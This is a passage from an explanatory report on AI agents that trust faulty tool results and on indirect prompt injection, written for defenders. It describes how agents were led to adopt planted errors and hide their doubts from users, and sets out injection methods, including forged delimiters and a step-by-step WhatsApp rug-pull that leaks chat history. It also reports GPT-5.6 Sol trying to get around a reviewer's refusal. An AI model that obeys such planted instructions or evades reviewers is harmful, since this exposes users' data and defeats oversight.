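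The adoption rate is the share of planted errors that end up in the agent's final answer, counting only errors that reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives percentages averaged over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate, plausible errors | Override rate, plausible errors | Adoption rate, other errors |
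|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 12.6 (unrelated), 36.9 (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 (false claim added) |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 24.5 (large) |

The models differed widely in how often they adopted a tool's errors, and the same model could do well with one tool and badly with another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7% of those from web search. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet adopted the executor's wrong number on 49.1% of the problems it could solve. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

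Agents were better at rejecting errors that were easy to spot. They adopted 56.3% of the plausible numerical errors when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was wrong. They adopted 13.0% of errors in addition, compared with 57.1% in logarithms, which are harder to check without a tool.

The agents may have deferred to the code executor partly because they were obeying the developer, since Yang and colleagues had told them to use the tool to solve the problem. When the same wrong numbers were presented as information from the user, six of the models adopted them 1.8% of the time on average, down from 40.2%. For web search, it made little difference whether the false text came from a tool or from the user. A developer who tells an agent to use a calculator should therefore also tell it what to do if the answer looks wrong.

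### Stronger models and longer tasks

Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions, with one attempt each.

| Model | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

The samples are too small to rank these models. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Still, the table shows that resisting commands and resisting false statements are separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks but adopted about half of the false answers here. Training a model to ignore unauthorised instructions seems to do little to make it doubt a search result that contains no such instructions.

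Errors from two tools can combine. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems that required looking up a literary fact, finding the matching number in a table and doing a calculation with it. When the tools returned correct results, the models solved over 98% of the problems. When both tools returned plausible errors, the models solved 26.2% using the sub-agent and code executor, and 19.8% using web search and the code executor. The office assistant does the same kind of task when it looks up an exchange rate and then multiplies by it.

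The highest rates, 94.7% for adoption and 91.9% for override, came from a test in which a sub-agent read a long document and the main agent answered a multiple-choice question about it. Without the sub-agent's report, the models got only 40.3% of these questions right. Guessing among the four options would get 25%, so some of the answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

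When an agent's final answer adopted an error from web search or the code executor, it warned the user that something was wrong only 4.2% of the time. Over half of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the rate is 1.5%.

Some models nevertheless detected a problem. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a wrong number from the code executor. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0%, but the model never warned the user. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% and the correct value in 64.2%, and the model warned the user in 6.9%.

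These figures slightly overstate how often the models had the right answer in their reasoning, because a remark about rounding counted as a conflict and a model could mention the correct value without endorsing it. But a user who saw only the final answer would have missed nearly all of these doubts. A host that receives the full reasoning could search it for signs of conflict and hold back the answer. This is less practical with providers that return only summaries, since most of the Gemini runs that adopted an error had no readable summary.

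### When a model should defer to a tool

An agent that adopts a false result has not necessarily made a bad decision. Suppose its own answer and the tool's disagree. Let a be the probability that the model's answer to this kind of question is wrong, and b the probability that the tool's answer is wrong. If their errors are independent, then

P(tool right, model wrong) = a(1 − b)

P(model right, tool wrong) = b(1 − a)

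Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of the tool:

odds = a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)]

The odds are greater than 1 whenever a is greater than b. An agent that must pick one of the two answers should therefore pick the answer from the source that is wrong less often. Both answers may be wrong, but that doesn't change which is more likely to be right.

The model error rates in the first and third rows below are close to those in the overreliance study. The other rates are invented for illustration.

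| Situation | Model's error rate | Tool's error rate | Odds, tool to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical search question | 45% | 5% | 15.5 to 1 |
| Question the model almost always gets right | 1% | 5% | 1 to 5.2 |
| Arithmetic with a sound code executor | 7% | 0.1% | 75 to 1 |
| Arithmetic when the result looks odd | 7% | 50% | 1 to 13 |

Deferring to the tool is the better policy on a typical search question. The six models on which Yang and colleagues tested remedies averaged about 53% without web search and 94.2% with correct search results. Even a model that gets 93% of its arithmetic right should normally defer to a code executor. Every altered result in the experiment was false, but the agents had no way to know that in advance.

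The second and fourth rows show where deferring to the tool is a mistake. An agent should use the error rate for the question at hand, which is very low for a fact like Laika's flight. It should also revise its estimate of the tool's reliability after seeing the result, because a search that returns "11" as the chancellor's name has probably gone wrong. Agents do this to some extent, which is why they reject more of the absurd errors, but they still accept too many errors on questions they can answer themselves.

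Good estimates of b are scarce. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic fault detector over 53,078 recorded results from 427 public tools and flagged 0.80% of them. This figure is only a rough guide, since some flags may be false alarms and the detector misses many faults. The rate also varies with the tool and how the host connects to it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, notes that a fault can arise anywhere between the agent and the underlying service, so a sound service can still yield a wrong result. An average rate also doesn't apply to a tool that behaves well until someone trusts it with something valuable.

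### Why the override rate is the better test

The adoption rate counts both sensible deference and overreliance. A model that cannot answer a question has little reason to reject a plausible result, so a less knowledgeable model will tend to have a higher adoption rate even if its judgement is just as good. The override rate excludes questions the model cannot answer.

Two models with similar adoption rates can have different override rates. On web search, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the smaller Qwen model with reasoning had adoption rates of 61.4% and 63.1%, but override rates of 49.5% and 38.5%. The Qwen model could answer fewer questions by itself, but it kept a larger share of the answers it had.

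The adoption rate rose from 59.7% on facts that never change to 76.6% on facts that change quickly, but the override rate rose only from 53.9% to 56.1%. Most of the rise in adoption therefore came from questions the models could not have answered anyway, so it is little evidence that they were more gullible about current affairs.

The ideal override rate is above zero. A model may correctly name a minister from its training data even when there is good reason to expect that someone else has since taken office, so accepting a tool's different answer can be reasonable. The model also can't check which of its answers a researcher will mark as correct. An agent could reach an override rate of zero by ignoring its tools, so the rate is useful only alongside the agent's accuracy when the tools are right.

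### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies and, for most of them, also measured accuracy when the tool's results were correct. They tested three instructions, each added to the agent's prompt: to compare the result with what the agent already knew, to make a substantively different check whenever the two conflicted, and to disclose any conflict to the user.

They also attached reliability labels to search results and told the agent to consider them. They trained three models further on web search, using examples of good runs, pairs of better and worse responses, or rewards for correct answers. They trained a fourth to imitate a teacher model. Finally, they tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it generates text. They calculated this pattern from the average difference between the model's activity after wrong results and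 correct ones.

The table gives changes in percentage points. A good remedy has a large negative number in the third column and a number near zero in the last. When a row covers several tools, its figures are averages over six models, given in the order the tools are listed. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest result.

| Remedy | Tested on | Adoption of plausible errors | Accuracy with correct results |
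|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to compare | Search, sub-agent, code | −5.3, −9.8, −9.0 | −3.3, −4.5, +0.2 |
| Instruction to verify | Search, sub-agent, code | −4.0, −4.0, −9.8 | −0.1, +1.8, +0.1 |
| Instruction to disclose | Search, sub-agent, code | −2.9, −1.0, −1.6 | −0.9, −1.8, +0.1 |
| Label saying "low" reliability | Search | −4.0 | Not measured |
| Training on good runs with correct results | Search, three models | −6.1 to +12.1 | −11.0 to −1.2 |
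| The same, plus runs that resisted errors | Search, three models | −4.5 to +9.7 | −8.9 to −2.2 |
| Training on preferred responses | Search, three models | −4.8 to −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.2 |
| Training with rewards for correct answers | Search, three models | −2.5 to +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| Training to imitate a teacher model | Search, one model | +1.5 to +3.1 | −34.5 to −20.1 |
| Weak steering | Code, three models | −13 to −3 | −1 to 0 |
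| Strong steering | Code, three models | −55 to −5 | −90 to −13 |

The instruction to verify offers the best balance. It reduced adoption with all three tools without measurably reducing accuracy, and a developer can add it in a minute. But the gain is small relative to the problem, since the agents still adopted about 70% of the plausible search errors. The effect also varied by model. The instruction cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 points with the code executor but raised one Qwen model's rate by 6.8 points with the sub-agent.

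The reliability labels need more testing. Yang and colleagues attached them only to false results, so it is unknown how much harm comes from wrongly marking a good result "low". Agents adopted false results labeled "high" about as often as unlabeled ones. The labels had no clear effect unless the prompt told the agent to consider them. They also require someone to know which results are unreliable, and finding that out is most of the difficulty.

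Training might still work with more data. The training sets had only 258 example runs and 327 preference pairs, and a model's developer could use far more. But the results also show a risk in the obvious approach of training on good runs with correct results. Using the tool's answer leads to success in those runs, so the model learns to use it. This may be why one model's adoption rate rose by 12.1 points.

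A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could almost perfectly distinguish correct results from false ones, even when the model had accepted both. The models therefore had information about the error that they did not use in their answers. Steering did not reliably turn this information into better answers. With weak steering, Gemma-4-31B accepted slightly fewer of the tool's false numbers, but it replaced some of them with other errors, and its accuracy on those problems fell from 17% to 7%.

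### What a second check must reach

Yang and colleagues made the instruction to verify difficult to carry out by planting the same false answer in later search results. An agent that searched again would usually find more support for the error. The code executor's errors were easier to detect because it distorted every number it printed, so an agent could have exposed them by asking for 1 + 1.

Tao and Yin (2026) tested how much the evidence behind a check matters in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their agents answered questions about data tables using tools that could return false results even though the tables were correct. In one experiment, an agent received a false result and then either started over or reviewed its work. When the new evidence was correct, the agent gave the right answer in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When the new evidence contained the same error, it failed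 all 48 times under both methods.

They also compared prompts on 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and corrupting only one result per run. A single attempt succeeded in 89% of cases, a second attempt with no instruction to verify anything in 100%, and a second attempt with a detailed checklist in 97%. The plain retry worked so well because the fault was gone by then. When an experiment corrupts only one call, a recovery attributed to a verification prompt may only reflect the benefit of trying again. The second attempt also roughly doubled the average run time, from 17 seconds to 36.

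Requiring the agent to check works better than making the check optional. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 maths problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the corrupted problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the host always asked for a review before accepting the answer, both solved 100%. When a checking tool was available but optional, they solved between 79% and 85%, and they called it in only 26 of 109 runs.

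Each model wrongly flagged a correct result in only one of 31 problems. However, the problems were easy enough to do without a tool, and an agent that repeated the corrupted call got the correct value. A required review would probably help less when the model can't answer the question itself and the tool is always wrong.

The office assistant's host should therefore require a figure to be checked against a different source before it leaves the company. A second web search for the exchange rate may return a copy of the same outdated page. A query to a central bank's service is much less likely to have the same error.

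### Faults that a program can catch

Some bad results, such as those with no usable value, can be identified without a model's judgement. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every call fail. In 14.1% of cases, the model either presented a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for not answering.

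Nearly all of these cases came from results marked as successful. The rate was zero when the result carried an error status and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the host check for empty, unreadable or missing fields and change the status to an error before the model reads the result, but they didn't test this.

They did test a short addition to the prompt that made the model write, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. This cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%, and a host can read the line automatically. But they tested it only on failed calls, so the experiment doesn't show how often the line would lead a model to reject a good result.

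A program has more trouble detecting a result that is well formed but wrong. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults in plausible text. For example, it could catch an exchange rate of −4 but would probably miss a paragraph that gives last year's rate as today's.

### Whether the agent made the call it reports

Even a perfect tool doesn't help if the agent misreports its output. An agent may tell a user that it found three e-mails from Anna when the mailbox reader found five or never ran. The host can check this because it runs the tool calls and keeps its own record of them.

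Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that does this with signed receipts. It works as follows:

1. The model requests a call, and the host runs it.
2. The host writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. The receipt also includes a hash of the input and of the output, which is a short code that changes if the text changes.
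3. The host signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge one.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with the receipt that supports it. It also marks whether the claim is a direct report or an inference.
5. A program compares the claims with the receipts and tells the user how well supported they are.

If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the tool call. If it reports three e-mails when the receipt records five, it has misstated the result. A statement like "Anna seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, so the program can confirm only that the e-mails behind it exist.

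Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The table shows how many of each kind it caught.

| Planted error | Detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Call that never happened | 94.2 |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3 |
| Wrong fact | 89.1 |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6 |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3 |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4 |

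The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but its rates for each type of error average about 87%, and the test had equal numbers of each type, so the overall rate should be the same. The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. It added about 12 milliseconds per answer, far less than the minutes needed for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a model ran as claimed. Real agents may make subtler mistakes than the planted ones, and open-weight models labeled their claims only about 85% of the time.

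The record matters more than the signature. If the receipts never leave the host, an ordinary log that the model cannot edit would support the same comparisons. Signing helps when receipts pass through storage or other programs that someone could tamper with. A reviewer would then need to check what the signature covers. In the format Basu prints, it covers the hashes but not the number of results or the extracted facts, so the host would have to recompute those from the original output.

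A valid receipt proves only that the tool returned a result, which may be false. An agent that repeats last year's exchange rate from a tool would pass every check. Basu acknowledges this and reports that the small share of wrong claims among the "fully verified" answers came mainly from errors in the tools' data.

The call record can also show that an agent skipped the work needed to support an answer that looks right. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector for agents that extract values from technical datasheets. It flags a run if the agent never used the tools for navigating the document or cross-checking the value. It caught every planted case on three models, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had created the cases by withholding the tools whose use the detector checks for. The detector checks only whether a tool ran, so it passes an agent that reads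 and cross-checks the wrong datasheet.

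## Keeping instructions in tool results from being obeyed

A tool result can be accurate and still contain harmful instructions. The message from the supplier's hijacked account gave the correct delivery date, but it also included an instruction to forward the user's last ten e-mails. A second source would have confirmed the date, and a signed receipt would have shown that the mailbox reader returned that message, but neither check would have stopped the assistant from forwarding the e-mails.

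Security researchers call an instruction planted in a tool result an indirect prompt injection. A third party puts the instruction in a web page, shared file or e-mail for someone's agent to read, and the user may have asked only for a summary. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, usually to get around the developer's rules.

### Instructions and data in one context

A language model calculates a probability for the next token from all the tokens before it:

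p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail are all among x₁ to xₙ, along with the markers that the host uses to separate one role's text from another's. The model processes these markers like any other tokens, so they have only the effect that training has given them. The host can label a passage as coming from the mailbox, but nothing in the model's architecture prevents that passage from determining the next tool call.

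Website developers once had much the same problem with databases. In an SQL injection (SQL is a language for sending commands to databases), a visitor types part of a database command into a box meant for something like a surname. A carelessly written site pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs both. The lasting fix was to send the database the command first, with a gap in it, and the surname separately. Because the database has already parsed the command, it treats whatever fills the gap as a surname.

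Language models have no equivalent of that gap. The office assistant's model reads the user's request and the e-mail together, rather than first settling what the user wants and then treating the e-mail as a value to fill in. The e-mail can therefore change how the model interprets the task.

Ignoring all instructions in tool results wouldn't work well, because users sometimes want an agent to follow them, such as those in a project's README file. The model therefore has to judge who wrote each instruction and whether that person has any authority over the task.

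### From Bing Chat to AgentDojo

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake and colleagues, introduced indirect prompt injection as a security problem. They argued that if an application feeds a model whatever it retrieves and lets the model call other services, a remote attacker can reach users without contacting them. They demonstrated attacks on applications they had built and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their observations were qualitative, so they showed that such attacks could work, but not how often.

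*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of how often agents obey instructions planted in tool results. It combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 that an attacker might want the agent to call, which gives 1,054 test cases. In each case, an ordinary request leads the agent to a tool result containing a planted instruction that asks for a harmful action or for private data. These attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in a ReAct loop 24% of the time. Adding a stock passage that pressed the agent to obey the planted instruction nearly doubled that rate.

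GPT-4 and its score are long out of date, but its attack success rate nearly doubled when only the wording of the attacks changed and the agent, the tools and the attacker's goals stayed the same. Every later attack success rate therefore also depends on how good the attacks were, as well as on how good the model was.

InjecAgent's cases were fixed exchanges. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, put the agent in a simulated workplace where its actions have effects, and researchers still use it in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a clear account of how it works:

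1. The agent gets an ordinary task in one of four settings: an office with e-mail, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; or the messaging program Slack. Its tools read and change the setting's data.
2. The data contains placeholders where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an e-mail or the contents of a file. The researcher fills them with the attack.
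3. The agent works until it finishes or gives up.
4. A program inspects the final state of the data to see whether the agent did the user's task, and whether it did what the attacker wanted. It might check whether money moved or an e-mail went out, so no language model has to judge the result.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks, which Debenedetti and colleagues combined with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. There are now more than 900. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as if the user had requested it. This is a useful control, because an agent that can't export a calendar when its user asks will look secure against any attack that involves exporting one.

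Each security case can end in four ways.

| | Attacker fails | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task done** | The intended outcome | The user gets the summary and sees nothing wrong |
| **User's task not done** | Safe, but no help to the user | The attack has replaced the task |

The attack success rate counts the cases in the right-hand column. AgentDojo measures usefulness separately, as the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes despite one. A developer needs all three figures because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one that reads the mail but can't work out how to reply.

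Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that the attacks and defences in the first version of AgentDojo were relatively simple. Later benchmarks addressed some of its limitations. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP plants its attacks in realistic web sessions and distinguishes an agent that starts on the attacker's goal from one that completes it. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and sometimes includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that makes the model ignore every instruction in a tool result could do very well on AgentDojo but fail the tasks with helpful instructions.

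### Marking the text that came from a tool

The simplest defence is to put a delimiter before and after each tool result and tell the model, in the standing instructions, that everything in between is data. This takes a few lines of code. In stronger versions, the host inserts a special character between the words of a result or converts the whole result into another encoding. The model can then recognise untrusted text at any point in a long passage, though it may understand the passage less well.

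Delimiters work only if outsiders can't forge them. If every result ends with the same line, an attacker can write that line halfway through an e-mail, and the text after it will appear to come from outside the result. The host can avoid this by choosing a new random delimiter for each call. It should also remove anything that imitates its role markers, much as WebGPT's designers replaced the bracket characters they used for links. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack called ChatInject, which forges these markers so that a tool result looks like text from a more privileged role.

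Even an unforgeable delimiter only marks where the text came from. The model still has to act on that information when choosing its next step, and a persuasive e-mail can sway it away from the developer's instruction. Marking is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but a host shouldn't rely on it.

The host can also attach the wrong label without an attacker forging anything. Suppose the office assistant writes a note each evening about the day's mail, and the host loads the note into the standing instructions the next morning. If the note repeats a stranger's instruction, that instruction now has the developer's authority, and the model may be following its training perfectly when it obeys.

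### Training a ranking of sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank the sources of their instructions. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Any third party whose text reaches the model can then use the private data and functions available to it. Operating systems deal with this by giving programs different privileges. Wallace and colleagues wanted models to give instructions different privileges too, and to follow the more privileged one when two conflict.

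"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction, first with examples of good responses and then with rewards. To train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, a developer can plant an instruction in a search result and reward the model for answering as it would have without it.

Models also learn to follow privileged roles from ordinary training data, even when nobody set out to teach this. *When Context Gets Root* points out that much of this data now consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system message. Such training may partly explain why Syed and Yasaei found that models trained for tool use obeyed instructions in tool results much less often than the same instructions in tool descriptions.

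But the better a model learns the ranking, the more damage a wrong label does. In the evening note example, a well-trained model is more likely than a badly trained one to obey the stranger. *When Context Gets Root* therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

A ranking that applies only to conflicts also gives the assistant no reason to refuse a request in a tool result that is compatible with the user's. For example, if the user asks for a summary of their mail and a message asks the assistant to send a copy of the summary to an accountant, the assistant can do both. OpenAI's current specification goes further by giving tool results no authority by default, but the model then has to recognise when the user has delegated some.

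Real systems may also need more levels than researchers have trained models to follow. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels, or tested every pair of levels against each other. k levels form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three levels have 3 and five have 10. The paper presents a five-level version and treats a violation as more serious the higher the level it overrides. It borrows the "no write up" rule from computer security, under which a lower level may not alter a higher one. An operating system's kernel enforces such a rule on every program, whereas training a language model only makes violations less likely.

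### Separate classifiers

A host can also use a second model, a classifier, to check each tool result for attacks before the agent reads it, or each tool call before the host runs it. *StepGuard* checks tool calls, and its tests on AgentDojo count both the attacks that succeed and the user tasks that the agent still completes.

A classifier for tool results has to recognise an attack from its text. That was fairly easy when attacks were bare commands to ignore earlier instructions. But Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now sees prompt injection less as an input-filtering problem and more as social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on a company's staff. A good fraudulent e-mail looks like ordinary business. For example, a message asking for a copy to be sent to the accountant is innocent if the accountant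 is real, but a classifier that reads only the message can't determine that.

Attacks are also rare in ordinary mail, so false alarms can outnumber real ones even more heavily than they do with scanners for tool descriptions. Suppose one e-mail in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. It would raise about 105 false alarms for each real one.

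A classifier that checks tool calls can ignore most of what the agent reads and concentrate on what the agent is about to do. It should flag an agent that tries to send ten messages to an unknown address when the user asked for a summary, but it can let the agent read a message without raising an alarm. This check assumes that harmful calls look different from harmless ones, so it does badly when an attack changes only a detail, such as the account number in a payment the user asked for. If the classifier is a language model that reads the tool results for context, an attacker's text in those results can mislead it too.

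An agent may also try to get around a block. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second model that reviews certain risky commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, with no attacker involved, that starts just after this reviewer has refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never did either. A host that finds an agent carrying out a stranger's instructions should stop the run and tell the user, since returning a refusal to the same misled model gives it another chance to get around the block.

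### The laboratories' figures for 2026

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives the main success rates for indirect attacks. The tests differ so much that only figures from the same test can be compared directly.

| Model and date of the card | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
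| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average over single queries | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Not stated in press coverage | 2.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 1,810 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's contests | At least one success in 15 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same card | The same 1,810 | At least one success in 15 | 27.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41 |
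| Claude Opus 4.8, same card | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Attacks in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Attacks while it operates a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8 |
| The same | The same | 200 | 78.6 |
| The same, with extra safeguards | The same | 200 | 57.1 |

The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's card. Cross (2026) reported the figure for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Digital Applied (2026) took the figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's card, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6.

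The number of attempts makes an enormous difference. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Astra's rate of 0.21%, this gives 3.1% for 15 attempts. The rate on Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%, so those were probably harder to resist than the average attack from OpenAI's own system. The 1,810 attacks come from contests that Gray Swan, a security company, held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so they could not have been written with Astra's weaknesses in mind. They covered coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

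Attempts aren't independent. If they were, the same formula, with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, would give an attacker of Opus 4.6 a 99% chance of at least one success by the 24th attempt, but the actual rate after 200 was 78.6%. Attacks must have failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. An average rate therefore reveals little about the risk to any particular assistant, whose one common task might be among those where attacks succeed easily.

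The kind of work matters even more than the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the restricted coding environment but eventually failed in most cases when it operated a computer through its screen. A developer who reads only the coding figure would badly underestimate the risk of an assistant that browses the web. The later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did worse on coding than Opus 4.6, probably because the later tests used stronger attacks.

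Newer models aren't always more resistant than older ones. OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol implies about 14 times as many successful attacks as its September figure for Astra, if the two tests are alike. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark but came between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. The table's figures therefore can't be used to predict how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the Fable 5.2 system card, which Anthropic released in November, has a section on prompt injection, a good starting point for developers choosing that model.

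### Whether training can solve the problem

The best case for training rests on GPT-Red, an attack-writing model that OpenAI describes in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which GPT-Red earned rewards for attacks that worked while other models learned to resist them, so both kept improving. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI trains its new models on the attacks GPT-Red finds.

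Resistance on OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 18 times fewer attacks succeeded. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Because OpenAI also trains the model on GPT-Red's attacks, the internal score may overstate the model's resistance. The Gray Swan result, where the attack success rate fell by about two thirds, is better evidence that the improvement carries over to attacks from other sources.

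In another test, less like a standard attack, OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could still reach a simulated message board full of messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a normal rate, but the difference between the two models is hard to dismiss.

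Sceptics reply that none of this gives the model a boundary between instructions and data. The paper on five-level hierarchies gives the common diagnosis that models lack any mechanism for telling the two apart. Training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in the kinds of text it was trained on, but attackers look for other kinds. An operating system is designed to refuse every unauthorised request for access to its kernel, not 99.79% of them, and any exception is a bug that someone can find and fix.

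OpenAI's own account is closer to the sceptics' view than its scores might suggest. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in OpenAI's web browser, describes a cycle of finding exploits and patching them before criminals use them. Comparing prompt injection to social engineering also implies that it is a risk to manage rather than eliminate, since no company expects training to protect its staff from every fraud.

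That comparison may somewhat understate the risk, because thousands of users run the same model, while people differ enough that an e-mail that fools one accountant may not fool the next. If an attacker sent one message to 100,000 assistants, and it worked as often as the average attack in OpenAI's internal test, it would succeed about 210 times. The attacker could also test versions of the message on a copy of the model first and send only the one that worked best.

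Strong evidence shows that training makes models less likely to obey instructions in tool results, but no published figure shows that it eliminates the problem. Whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. If an assistant only summarises mail, a 0.21% chance of a distorted summary may be tolerable. If it can also send mail or move money, the host needs some protection that still holds when the model obeys an injected instruction, such as a design in which text from tools can't determine the agent's actions.

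### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much better evidence of injection attacks in tests than in actual crimes. EchoLeak, a well-documented flaw, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Cross describes it as a way to extract data through indirect injection without any action by the user. The listing shows that the attack was possible in a product many companies used, but not that a criminal ever carried it out.

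In 2026, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders. The machine and the effects were real, although the attack was carried out on behalf of the machine's owner. Lang also mentions attackers who planted instructions in Wikipedia articles, hoping an agent would read and obey them.

Cross also cites an estimate from IBM that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. This suggests that companies are reporting such breaches, but an average cost doesn't show how many there have been. Victims may also not notice a breach. If the office assistant forwards ten messages to a stranger, its user still gets a good summary of the morning's mail, and the only trace may be an entry in the sent folder or the host's log.

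## Rechecking tools that were approved earlier

The supplier of an approved tool may have to pass only one review, whereas a stranger who plants instructions in an e-mail has to get past the host's defences every time. Suppose the office assistant's developer approved a tool for sending e-mail in March. By June, the supplier may have rewritten the tool's description or released new code. Even if nothing has changed, the approved code may already have contained a harmful step that runs only under certain conditions.

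Honest suppliers also change their tools to fix bugs and add features, so a host can't treat every change as an attack. But it can detect changes and decide which ones need a new approval.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a description that changes after approval, known as a rug pull, can expose a user's private messages. The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. They controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The attack worked as follows:

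1. The user installs the second server, sees a harmless description of the fact tool and approves it.
2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description, which contains false rules for sending WhatsApp messages.
3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent follows the false rules, addresses the message to the attacker's number and adds the user's chat history to it.
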